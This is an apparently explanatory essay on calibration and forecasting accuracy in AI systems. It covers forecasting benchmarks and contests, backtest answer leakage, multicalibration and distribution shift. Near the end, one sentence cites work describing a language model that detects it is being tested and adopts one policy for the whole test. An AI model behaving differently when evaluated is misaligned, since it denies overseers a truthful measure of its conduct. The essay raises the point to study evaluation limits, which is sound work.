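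*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much of ForecastBench's market scores could be explained by copying the market price. The benchmark reports results as a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The institute that runs the benchmark tests its own simple models both with and without the market price.

| Forecaster, on market questions | Brier Index, August 2026 |
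|---|---|
| Institute's own models, no price shown (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models, price shown (median) | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best entry | 76.6 |

Seeing the price raised the scores of the institute's models by about 16 points, but they would have scored even higher by copying it exactly. The superforecasters also saw prices, and some of their written explanations mention them. Cassi and the superforecasters each scored about five points higher than copying the price would have, so copying alone can't explain either score.

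Dominus then tested all 527 entries with enough resolved questions. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were reliably worse than the market and none was reliably better. Before the correction, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat the market. But 90 entries had no clear disadvantage, and about two of those would appear to beat the market by chance even if none had a real edge.

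Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi should be tested without the correction because other people had named them in advance. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start, but less so for Cassi, because the institute singled out its system for ranking first on largely the same forecasts.

The count of 442 also overstates how many entrants failed to match the market price in their prompts. The benchmark's adjustment uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate by 0.008 on the Brier score. An entrant who copied the price in the prompt would therefore score worse than the market. On the public leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries (75%) scored no better than the older price. The test also understates the edge of any entrant who started from that price.

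Changes in the published index can also mislead. The superforecasters' forecasts had not changed since 2024, but their index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because new questions had made the pool harder. About half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so much of the benchmark consists of events that traders consider almost settled.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

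Metaculus runs a contest that avoids both the copying and the old human forecasts. Ten professional forecasters with strong records answer the same new questions as the bots, at the same time, and the bots can't see their answers. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the questions the professionals didn't answer, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't affect which bots were picked. It then combined each group of ten into a team, using the median of the members' forecasts for yes-or-no questions.

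The score compares the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome, on a logarithmic scale. On a yes-or-no question, a one-point difference means one team's probability for that outcome was about 1% higher in relative terms, such as 50.5% instead of 50%.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
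| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In spring the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals might really have been almost five points better or the bots two points better. The professionals scored higher on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points per question for summer, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally skilled, luck would produce a gap at least that wide in about 94 of every 100 such contests. The spring p-value of 0.247 came from a one-sided test and corresponds to about 0.49 on a two-sided one.

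The best people still outperformed the best bots individually. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. The combined forecast of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far below the top ten.

In an open Metaculus tournament that summer, AI agents held five of the top ten places in late August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville is a former sceptic who now works with an AI forecasting company. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, and that nobody yet knows how far this extends to other kinds of question, such as how one event would change the chance of another. This conclusion fits the results from both ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests, provided that "AI" means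 the best specialised systems and not any chatbot with a forecasting prompt.

### Calibration errors of current models

The contests measure accuracy, so a system could match the professionals' scores with worse calibration if its discrimination were better. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) measured the calibration of five models directly with KalshiBench, a set of questions from the American prediction market Kalshi. The models answered 300 questions that resolved in October and November 2025, and they could not search for news. The ECE ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. With 300 questions in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get about 0.06 by chance, so even the best result was about twice that.

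Combining Nel's ten bins into five shows where Claude Opus 4.5 went wrong.

| Forecasts | Number | Average forecast | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 68 | 10% | 19% |
| 20–40% | 73 | 30% | 34% |
| 40–60% | 70 | 50% | 34% |
| 60–80% | 53 | 69% | 64% |
| 80–100% | 36 | 91% | 69% |

The model's calibration curve is flatter than the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. The model did separate likely events from unlikely ones, and its Brier score of 0.227 was slightly better than the 0.24 it would have received by always forecasting the base rate of 40%.

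GPT-5.2 had the worst result, probably because it misinterpreted the prompt. Each model was supposed to give a yes-or-no answer and then its confidence that the correct answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50% only once, so it seems to have reported its confidence in whichever answer it had just given. That would also explain why, when it gave a number above 90%, only about a third of the events happened but 72% of its answers were correct.

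Read that way, GPT-5.2 was about 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time, which is still clearly overconfident, but much less so than an ECE of 0.395 suggests. DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B also answered "no" much more often than they gave numbers below 50%, so their calibration errors are probably inflated too. Nel concludes from GPT-5.2's result that extended reasoning harms calibration, but that conclusion needs a new test with a clearer prompt. Nel also gives superforecasters an ECE of 0.03 to 0.05 but cites no data, so the contrast between models and people is less exact than it looks.

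*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduced a newer test, FABench, which posed 287 questions as if the date were July 1, 2026. Models could search an archive of older news and a filtered version of the web. GPT-6 Astra had a Brier Index of 58.4 and an ECE of 0.058. Claude Opus 5.5 was almost as accurate, with a Brier Index of 57.5, but it was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.110.

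GPT-6 Astra's expected calibration error (ECE) is about what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get by chance on this many questions, though a test this small could easily miss a calibration error of several percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5's ECE is nearly twice as high. The two models are about equally accurate, but the difference in calibration could matter a great deal to anyone who acts when a probability crosses a fixed threshold.

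Research in the archive and on the web raised the accuracy of all eight models that used it and lowered the ECE of seven. On the 54 questions that matched a Polymarket contract, the leading models did about as well as the market with research, but every model did worse than the market without it. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) also found that models forecast poorly from memory. Four Claude models that saw only the wording of Polymarket questions had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for the base rate (lower is better). In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), training on resolved questions lowered one small model's ECE from 0.185 to 0.128.

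Research can't correct a mistake that the sources share. One FABench question asked whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. The models gave probabilities between 72% and 99%, with or without research, and the film earned $43.1 million. Every published forecast was too high, so more searching only turned up more overestimates.

### How answers leak into tests on past events

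FABench is a backtest, meaning its questions had already resolved when the models answered them. This let the researchers score the forecasts immediately, but a model with access to an outcome can appear to have predicted it. A model with no information about 100 evenly balanced questions would give 50% to each and get a Brier score of 0.25. If the answers to 20 of them leaked, its score would drop to 0.20. That improvement is more than twice the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025.

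The simplest leak is through training data. A model trained on text from after an event may have memorized the outcome, and instructing it to ignore the outcome doesn't remove it. Testers therefore use events from after the end of a model's training data, but this is easy to get wrong. Li and colleagues treat questions that resolved from June 30, 2025 onwards as new to all four Claude models, yet they list January 2026 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data. If that date is right, the training data could include many of the outcomes. Sonnet 4.6 scored no better than the other models, so any leak was probably small, but the comparison can't rule one out.

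Search is harder to control. A search engine can restrict results to pages published before a certain date, but publishers may have updated those pages since, or a sidebar may show current headlines. The order of the results can also reveal the answer, because pages that later events made important rank higher. Wang and colleagues had a language model check every web page for later information without seeing the question or its answer. The model withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages, even though the search engine was already set to return only older ones.

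A filter that compares pages with the known outcome can deprive models of evidence that a real forecaster would have had. In another benchmark, Agentic Time Machine, such a filter removed a legitimate forecast of award nominations because the forecast had turned out to be right.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how testers can also leak answers by their choice of questions. Suppose that in July a researcher writes 20 questions of the form "Will this happen by December 31?", and each event has a 40% chance. By mid-September, perhaps four of the events have happened and the other 16 questions are still open. If the researcher keeps only the settled questions, the answer to all four is yes. A forecaster who correctly gave 40% to every question would appear to be 60 points too low. A forecaster who noticed the pattern could answer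 100% every time and get a perfect score without knowing anything about the events.

FABench may have a mild form of this bias. Its questions had deadlines up to 184 days after July 1, or about the end of the year, but all had settled by mid-September. A question with a December deadline can usually settle in September only if the event has already happened. The paper also discloses that some questions were written with the outcomes visible. The answer to 62% of the questions was yes. Errors of this kind affect calibration results even when no information about the outcomes has leaked to the model.

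Wang and colleagues checked how much the models could have gained from web pages that leaked later information. Their news archive contained only pages saved before July 1, so it had no information about later events. Models that searched only this archive gained about four fifths as much accuracy as models that also used the filtered web, so most of the improvement from research must have come from information that was available at the time.

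Live tests such as ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests avoid these leaks because the answers don't exist yet. But they are slow, and scores from different seasons aren't directly comparable because the questions change.

### Confidence in their own answers

Language models also express confidence about questions that already have answers, such as exam questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that a large model assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the options in multiple-choice questions when the questions were in a suitable format. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones. The models could also estimate, with some success, whether an answer they had just proposed was true.

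Good calibration at this stage isn't surprising. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of a text, and its predictions are graded by the log score, which penalizes exaggerated confidence.

Companies then train models further on human preferences, which replaces the proper score with a reward for answers people like. If people prefer one answer even slightly, the model can get the highest reward by always giving it, so its probabilities no longer need to match how often it is right. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the pretrained model's ECE on part of the MMLU exam as 0.007. After further training, which included training on human preferences, it was 0.074.

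Some of this miscalibration is easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that their preference-trained models looked overconfident, but that raising the "temperature" largely fixed this. A higher temperature moves all of a model's probabilities closer to equal by the same rule. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns 99% into 86%. The correction worked because the models' probabilities were too extreme but still ranked the answers sensibly.

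These older results concern the probabilities inside the network. Most users of current chatbots see only a number the model writes, which may not match those probabilities. If the reinterpretation above is right, the GPT-5.2 result on KalshiBench is one recent measurement of such numbers, and the model's confidence was about 15 points too high.

A model made a much larger error when predicting what it could achieve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each on August 12, 2026, and then worked on them until September 1. The researchers excluded 13 problems that already had solutions or were faultily stated. Of the remaining 87, the model solved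 nine (about 10%), with computer-checked proofs.

| Model's stated chance of success | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The model's forecasts gave it an average 62% chance of solving each problem, but it solved 10% of them. Its expected calibration error was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model often treated a promising way to simplify a problem as a nearly complete proof. For example, it gave its 90% forecast for a problem that it reduced to a set of inequalities it couldn't prove.

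If the model's probabilities had been calibrated, it would have solved about 62% of the problems, even though it used those probabilities to choose them. The instructions may have contributed to the error. They required 100 open problems that the model had at least a 50% chance of solving, and if it could find only 20, it could complete the list only by inflating its estimates for the rest. The experiment didn't test forecasts below 50%, and several of the problems were related, so the nine successes were not independent.

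The forecasts were still useful for deciding which problems to try first with limited computing time. If we pick one solved and one unsolved problem at random, there is a 71% chance that the solved one had the higher forecast. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75%. That is 24%, far below what was forecast, but the model solved only five of the other 70 problems, or 7%.

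## Why can good average calibration hide error in the cases that matter most?

Suppose an engineer reviews 1,000 proposed changes at chemical plants and gives each one a 2% chance of causing an accident. Of these, 950 are routine, such as replacing a valve, and none causes an accident. The other 50 use reactions that no plant has run before, and 20 of them cause accidents. Overall, 2% of the changes caused accidents, so the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. But 40% of the novel changes caused accidents, twenty times the forecast rate.

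A plant that blocks any change with an estimated risk above 10% would have let all 1,000 go ahead. If the engineer had given 0% to the routine changes and 40% to the novel ones, the plant would have blocked the 50 novel changes and prevented all 20 accidents.

This criticism is fair only if the engineer could have told the two kinds of change apart beforehand. After the accidents, anyone can group the 20 failures with 30 harmless changes and point out that 40% of the group failed, and no forecaster could avoid that.

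### Errors that cancel

Expected calibration error (ECE) keeps errors in different bins from cancelling, but errors within a bin can still cancel. The engineer was 2 points too high on 950 changes and 38 points too low on 50. Each set of errors totals 1,900 points, so the two cancel.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a real case of this in a system that estimates how likely a language model's answers are to be correct. They had already calibrated the system separately on each topic. On computer-security questions where it gave 70–80% confidence, its average confidence was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But when the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning before answering, only 50.0% of its final answers were correct, compared with 90.6% for the rest.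 The system's average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

Calibration error can also differ by language and subject. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), which covers eight model families and more than 100 languages, reports that models built mainly around English, such as LLaMA3, were calibrated only in English. A test with mostly English questions would have missed the problem. In forecasting, *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that some models were well calibrated on politics and geopolitics, while others had larger errors on entertainment and technology.

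### Frequent cases dominate the average

Separating the two kinds of change reveals the engineer's error, but averaging the results hides most of it. The average gap between forecast and outcome is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 38 = 3.8 points, slightly less than the 4.3 points that Turtel and colleagues measured for Polymarket's prices. Half of the 3.8 points comes from harmless overestimates of the risk from routine work. If an accident with a novel reaction does 100 times as much damage as one with a valve, the average gap rises to 32 points when we weight each change by the damage an accident would do.

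Scoring rules usually count each question once too. The engineer's Brier score is 0.0196, and forecasts of 0% and 40% would have scored 0.0120. That improvement is less than half the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters on ForecastBench in 2025, although the better forecasts would have prevented every accident. The log score falls further, from 0.098 to 0.034. But if these 1,000 forecasts were part of a test with 100,000 questions, the improvement would be a hundredth as large under either rule. A guarantee about a predictor's average error, like the one LawZero's researchers offer for Scientist AI, can hide rare errors in the same way.

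This weighting also affects which forecasters look best. In their paper on pitfalls in testing language models, Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 questions, half about events with a 50% chance and half about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but answers 50% on every other question gets a Brier score of about 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events beyond their 5% chance, but lowers the Brier score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15, gets about 0.10 overall and ranks higher.

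### Forecasts that fail together

The engineer might have given every novel change 2% for the same reason, such as a belief that standard cooling systems can control any reaction. If that belief is false, all 50 forecasts are probably too low.

As an extreme case, suppose that all 1,000 changes depend on a belief that has a 98% chance of being true, and that every change will cause an accident if the belief is false and none will if it is true. Then 2% is the correct forecast for each change, but the record will show either no accidents or 1,000, and most likely none. If the changes were independent, 1,000 without an accident would be overwhelming evidence that the risk was below 2%, but here they amount to a single test of the belief.

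The answers to political questions often depend on one event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone forecasting American politics in 2025 from September 2024, before the presidential election that would decide many of the answers. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and every answer is "yes" if one candidate wins and "no" if the other does. If the election is a toss-up, an honest forecaster says 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who says 100% gets either a perfect 0 or the worst possible score, 1. When many forecasters compete, a gambler who happened to pick the right candidate will probably come first.

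Consulting several models gives little protection if they share an assumption. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that they behave like one noisy oracle.

The correlation overstates how similar the three models' mistakes are. Spiro defines each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so even unrelated forecasts would have correlated errors. If half the questions resolved "yes", two forecasters who picked numbers at random between 40% and 60% would have an error correlation of 0.99. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. These are old models, but newer ones can share mistakes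 too, as the FABench models did about *Moana*.

### Questions that never reach the record

A tester can score a forecast only if the question is clear enough to settle and its deadline has passed. Both conditions exclude questions that people care about.

A scoring deadline can exclude slow events from the resolved questions. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California, and nobody can score them fairly until 2038. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquakes, which reached magnitude 7.1 in an area where the forecast chance of one above 6.7 was under 10%. That result alone doesn't show that the forecast was too low, because the forecasts for areas that have been quiet so far remain open until 2038.

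Lehmann measured the size of this bias, which may also affect FABench. In a simulation of 100,000 events with a perfect forecaster, the forecasts looked too low until all the deadlines had passed. On Metaculus, only 35 of 2,018 resolved questions had deadlines later than the day Lehmann collected the data, but including them raised the observed frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. The bias can also make a forecaster whose probabilities are slightly too high look calibrated.

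Lehmann proposes dropping every question whose deadline hasn't passed. This makes the test fair, but it leaves only questions about periods short enough to have ended. Lehmann also suggests that forecasters give a probability for each year, which would let testers score the forecasts for years that are already over.

Question writers also favor some subjects over others. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions. Half of them came from a single database of armed conflict and followed a few templates, while only 259 of the 6,402 concerned science and technology. A model could do well on many questions drawn from data series by assuming that next month will resemble last month, and we could learn little from that record about how well it would forecast the month when a war starts.

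Questions that a program writes from news articles have a different bias, because journalists mostly report things that happened. If a company closes in January, reporters lose interest in it, and the program is unlikely to ask about the company's revenue in September. That question would have been reasonable a year earlier, and the correct answer would have been zero. The test therefore leaves out a case in which a model that assumed business as usual would have been wrong.

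### Calibration within every group

Testing groups separately can keep errors in one group from cancelling errors in another. Multicalibration requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group on a list, including groups that overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) to make algorithms fairer. They worried that a lender might assign everyone in a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. Those forecasts would be calibrated for the community as a whole but too low for its most creditworthy members.

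The algorithm starts with any set of forecasts and corrects them using cases with known outcomes. Fedorova and colleagues describe a simple version:

1. For each group and each forecast value, compare the forecast with the share of those events that happened.
2. Find the combination with the largest error, measured as its share of all cases times the square of the gap.
3. Replace the forecast for those cases with the observed share.
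4. Repeat until the remaining errors are within a chosen tolerance.

Suppose the list for the chemical plants contains "all changes" and "novel changes". The algorithm first raises the forecast for the novel changes to 40%. The other 950 changes, still at 2%, are all routine, so the algorithm lowers them to 0% if the tolerance is strict enough. Each correction reduces the Brier score on these data by the error in step 2, which is 0.05 × 0.38² = 0.0072 for the first and 0.95 × 0.02² = 0.0004 for the second. The algorithm must eventually stop because the Brier score can't fall below zero.

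Fedorova and colleagues applied the method to answers from Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on four sets of questions. They had another language model label features of the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Adding groups based on these features lowered the Brier score on new questions by 4.5% to 15.0%, compared with grouping by topic alone. The features helped to locate errors that grouping by topic had hidden, even though few users would demand calibration on answers whose reasoning revised an earlier claim.

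Adding more groups requires little extra data, but including smaller groups requires much more. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved a bound on the number of cases needed that grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles the bound. If the smallest group's share of the population falls by a factor of 100, the bound rises by a factor of 1,000.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) examines how many cases are needed to reduce calibration error. Ordinary calibration with an error of at most ε takes about 1/ε² cases. Multicalibration has the same rate if the list of groups is fixed. If the list can grow as ε shrinks, multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the paper proves that no method can do better in general. Making the error ten times smaller then takes about 1,000 times as many cases, instead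 of 100.

The ε in these results limits each group's error multiplied by the group's share of all cases. The engineer's forecasts for the novel changes were 38 points too low, but those changes were only 5% of the total, so their weighted error was 0.38 × 0.05 = 0.019. A forecaster could therefore meet a standard of ε = 0.02 and still make the engineer's mistake. To guarantee that the forecasts for novel changes were within 5 points on average, a tester would need ε = 0.0025. Someone would also have to put "novel changes" on the list of groups, with a definition that anyone can apply before the outcomes are known.

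### Moving to a new population

A multicalibrated predictor can also help with populations that nobody has tested yet. Suppose hospital A has records of its patients' outcomes, and hospital B has a different mix of patients. Let w(x) be how common patients with characteristics x are in B relative to A. If patients with the same characteristics face the same risk in both hospitals, the difference between B's real rate and the average forecast there is

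the average over A's patients of w(x) × (y − p(x))

where p(x) is the forecast and y is the outcome. Statisticians usually estimate w separately for each new population. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, instead train a predictor on A so that this average is close to zero for many possible weightings at once. It will then be about right on average in any new hospital whose patients differ in one of those ways. They proved that its error is at most that of the usual method plus two terms, one for imperfect multicalibration and one for how poorly the chosen weightings fit the real difference.

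At a plant where half of the changes are novel, the corrected forecasts of 0% and 40% would average 20%, which is right if the novel reactions are as dangerous as before. If the novel reactions are a new kind with an 80% risk, the forecasts will still average 20%, but 40% of the changes will cause accidents. The theorem allows for changes in the mix of cases, but it assumes that the risk of each kind of case stays the same.

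Kim and colleagues tested the method by using one American health survey to predict the 15-year death rate in another. The rate was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second. An ordinary machine-learning model missed the second rate by 1.1 percentage points, and the multicalibrated version missed it by 0.5.

The method did less well where deaths were rare. Among people aged 18 to 24 in the second survey, 2.2% died. The ordinary model predicted 8.3% and the multicalibrated one 4.0%. That is a large improvement, but using the first survey's rate for the same age group, 3.8%, would have been slightly more accurate.

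In another experiment, on voting, Kim and colleagues exaggerated the differences between the populations. A predictor corrected with decision trees did well when a decision tree also generated the difference, but had considerable errors when a logistic formula generated it. So the designer has to guess how future populations will differ.

Newer work relaxes some of these limits. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which both the accurate average and multicalibration carry over to the new population. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and Liu, 2024) defines groups using outcomes as well as characteristics, which helps with some changes in the risks themselves.

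### No guarantee for every single case

A guarantee for each case would make the list of groups unnecessary, but no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the world. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies prediction intervals, such as a doctor's statement that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. A technique called conformal prediction can guarantee that at least 95% of such intervals will contain the real result, if new patients come from the same population as the earlier ones.

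But that 95% is an average over patients. If 4% of the patients are under 25, the intervals could be wrong for all of them and still reach 95% overall by being right for 99% of everyone else.

Earlier researchers had proved that when patients' characteristics vary continuously, intervals guaranteed to have a 95% chance of containing the response of every possible patient must be infinitely wide on average, which makes them useless. The records contain nobody exactly like the new patient, so without assumptions that patient's response could be anything.

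Barber and colleagues therefore tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the patients. A crude way to meet it is to make the intervals so wide that they fail for only 0.5% of all patients. Even if every failure fell in one such subgroup, at most 5% of its patients would get a wrong interval. Barber and colleagues proved that, without assumptions, no method can do substantially better. To guarantee the same coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 1% of patients, the intervals would have to fail for no more than 0.05% of all patients.

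Estimating probabilities has a similar limit. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites impossibility results for estimating the average outcome among people with given characteristics. When the outcome is a yes-or-no event, that average is the event's probability for those people.

Forecasters can still protect a limited set of groups. Barber and colleagues give a method that covers groups of patients who resemble one another, and how practical it is depends on how complicated the set of groups is. Another option is to assume that similar cases have similar risks, which is reasonable for two patients a year apart in age. But engineers may disagree about which earlier reactions are similar to one that no plant has run before, and the forecast depends on which ones they choose.

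### What happens when the cases change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to train or test a system and the cases it is used on. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues measured its effect on calibration in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained networks to recognise ordinary photographs, then tested them on versions with 16 types of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. They also scrambled some of the inputs to a network that predicts whether people will click on advertisements.

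They tested temperature scaling, with the temperature chosen using familiar examples. The same correction later worked on Anthropic's preference-trained models. They also tested an ensemble, which averages the forecasts of ten networks trained from different random starting points. The table gives the ECE on shifted data. A quarter of the distorted versions had an error above the upper quartile.

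| Method | CIFAR-10 photos, median | CIFAR-10 photos, upper quartile | ImageNet photos, median | ImageNet photos, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |

Temperature scaling gave good calibration on familiar photographs, but its calibration error grew quickly as the distortions became stronger. On ad clicks, it did worse than no correction. The ensembles stayed the best calibrated on distorted photographs, probably because networks with different starting points make similar predictions on familiar images but different ones on strange images, where averaging them gives a less extreme prediction.

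Cases that fit none of the known categories were even harder. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to identify ten classes of bacteria from their DNA and then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes. When the best method gave a confidence of at least 90%, it was right less than 65% of the time.

Language models, including the one Damani and colleagues trained to report its confidence, have similar problems. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that a model trained on human preferences was clearly overconfident under distribution shift, and that temperature scaling removed only part of the overconfidence.

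Developers can also choose the wrong method if they rely on results from familiar data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares ways to estimate a model's confidence when the language or subject changes. When the language changed, the main method had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08, against 0.14 for the model's raw probabilities. When the mathematics problems changed, a variant that had done well on familiar data did worse than the raw probabilities.

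### The case that forecasting skill carries over

Forecasting is less fragile than these results may suggest. The superforecasters of the Good Judgment Project stayed ahead of other volunteers on new questions about many countries and kinds of event. The best bots trailed professional forecasters on new Metaculus questions in 2024 and 2025, but a team of them came close to matching the professionals in spring and summer 2026. Starting from a base rate, looking for evidence on both sides and updating in small steps help with almost any subject. A good forecaster also treats novelty as evidence, so wouldn't give an untried reaction the same 2% as a new valve.

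Training can also improve calibration on subjects it did not cover. *CALIBER* (2026) describes models that learned to state their confidence before and after solving mathematics problems. They had a lower ECE than the strongest rival method on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a model trained on easy science questions remained well calibrated on harder science questions and common-sense questions. The model from Damani and colleagues was much worse on unfamiliar tasks, but its calibration error there was still less than half that of a model trained only for correctness.

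This is good evidence that some skill carries over, but most of it consists of comparisons with other forecasters or methods. Someone deciding whether to run an untried reaction needs to know how far the forecast is from the real risk, and a forecast that is more accurate than others may still be too far off. *CALIBER* describes calibration on unfamiliar data as still challenging. The forecasting contests pose new questions, but mostly of familiar kinds, and Paleka and colleagues found little evidence that success on current benchmarks carries over to forecasting in general.

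A better test would have independent judges label questions as novel or routine before anyone makes a forecast, without telling the forecasters the labels. If the best forecasters on routine questions were also the best on novel ones, and stayed calibrated on the novel ones, the defenders would have a strong case. The test should cover several separate periods, so that one election or pandemic can't decide the result. AI developers could also keep whole subjects out of training and then test their systems on those subjects.

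Even a fairly small test of this kind could catch an error as large as the engineer's. If the novel changes really had a 2% risk and were independent, only about one in 300 tests of 50 changes would have five or more accidents. There were actually 20 accidents. Checking a forecast of one in a million would take far more outcomes.

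## How many outcomes would it take to check a very small probability?

The number of outcomes needed to check a very small probability is easiest to calculate when nothing has gone wrong yet.

### The rule of three

Suppose each operation at a plant has the same chance p of causing an accident, independently of the others. The chance of n operations without an accident is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If no accident has happened, the usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

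(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a claim that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000, the plant needs about 30,000 uneventful operations. For larger risks, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives exact figures of 29 clean trials for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

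One accident raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so supporting the same claim would then take about 47,000 operations. A clean record is unlikely unless the plant is much safer than claimed. If the risk is exactly 1 in 10,000, the plant has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 operations without an accident, compared with 74% if the risk is 1 in 100,000.

The rule can show that a risk is no higher than forecast, but an engineer has to observe accidents to measure the risk itself. Estimating the accident rate to within 20% takes about 100 accidents, or about a million operations if the rate is 1 in 10,000.

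The arithmetic also assumes that the trials resemble real use and don't all depend on the same belief, such as the engineer's belief about cooling systems. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a language model detects that it is being tested and adopts a single policy for the whole test. Additional trials then can't reveal anything beyond that policy.

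### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft designers faced this problem decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, so the requirement isn't absurdly strict.

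Littlewood and Strigini asked how much confidence a clean test should give someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This is 50% when t = t₀. A billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years, would therefore give only even odds of another billion.

Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but most of the final estimate then has to come from that knowledge. In one version of their model, the time the program has an even chance of surviving is b + t₀, where b is the engineer's estimate of this time before the test and t₀ is the length of the test. An engineer who wants this time to be a million hours, but can test for only 1,000, must have estimated 999,000 hours before the test.

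Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence could justify such a belief. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier products, a person with no prior opinion should give the next one a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. Dawid's simple rain forecaster uses the same formula after n wet days.

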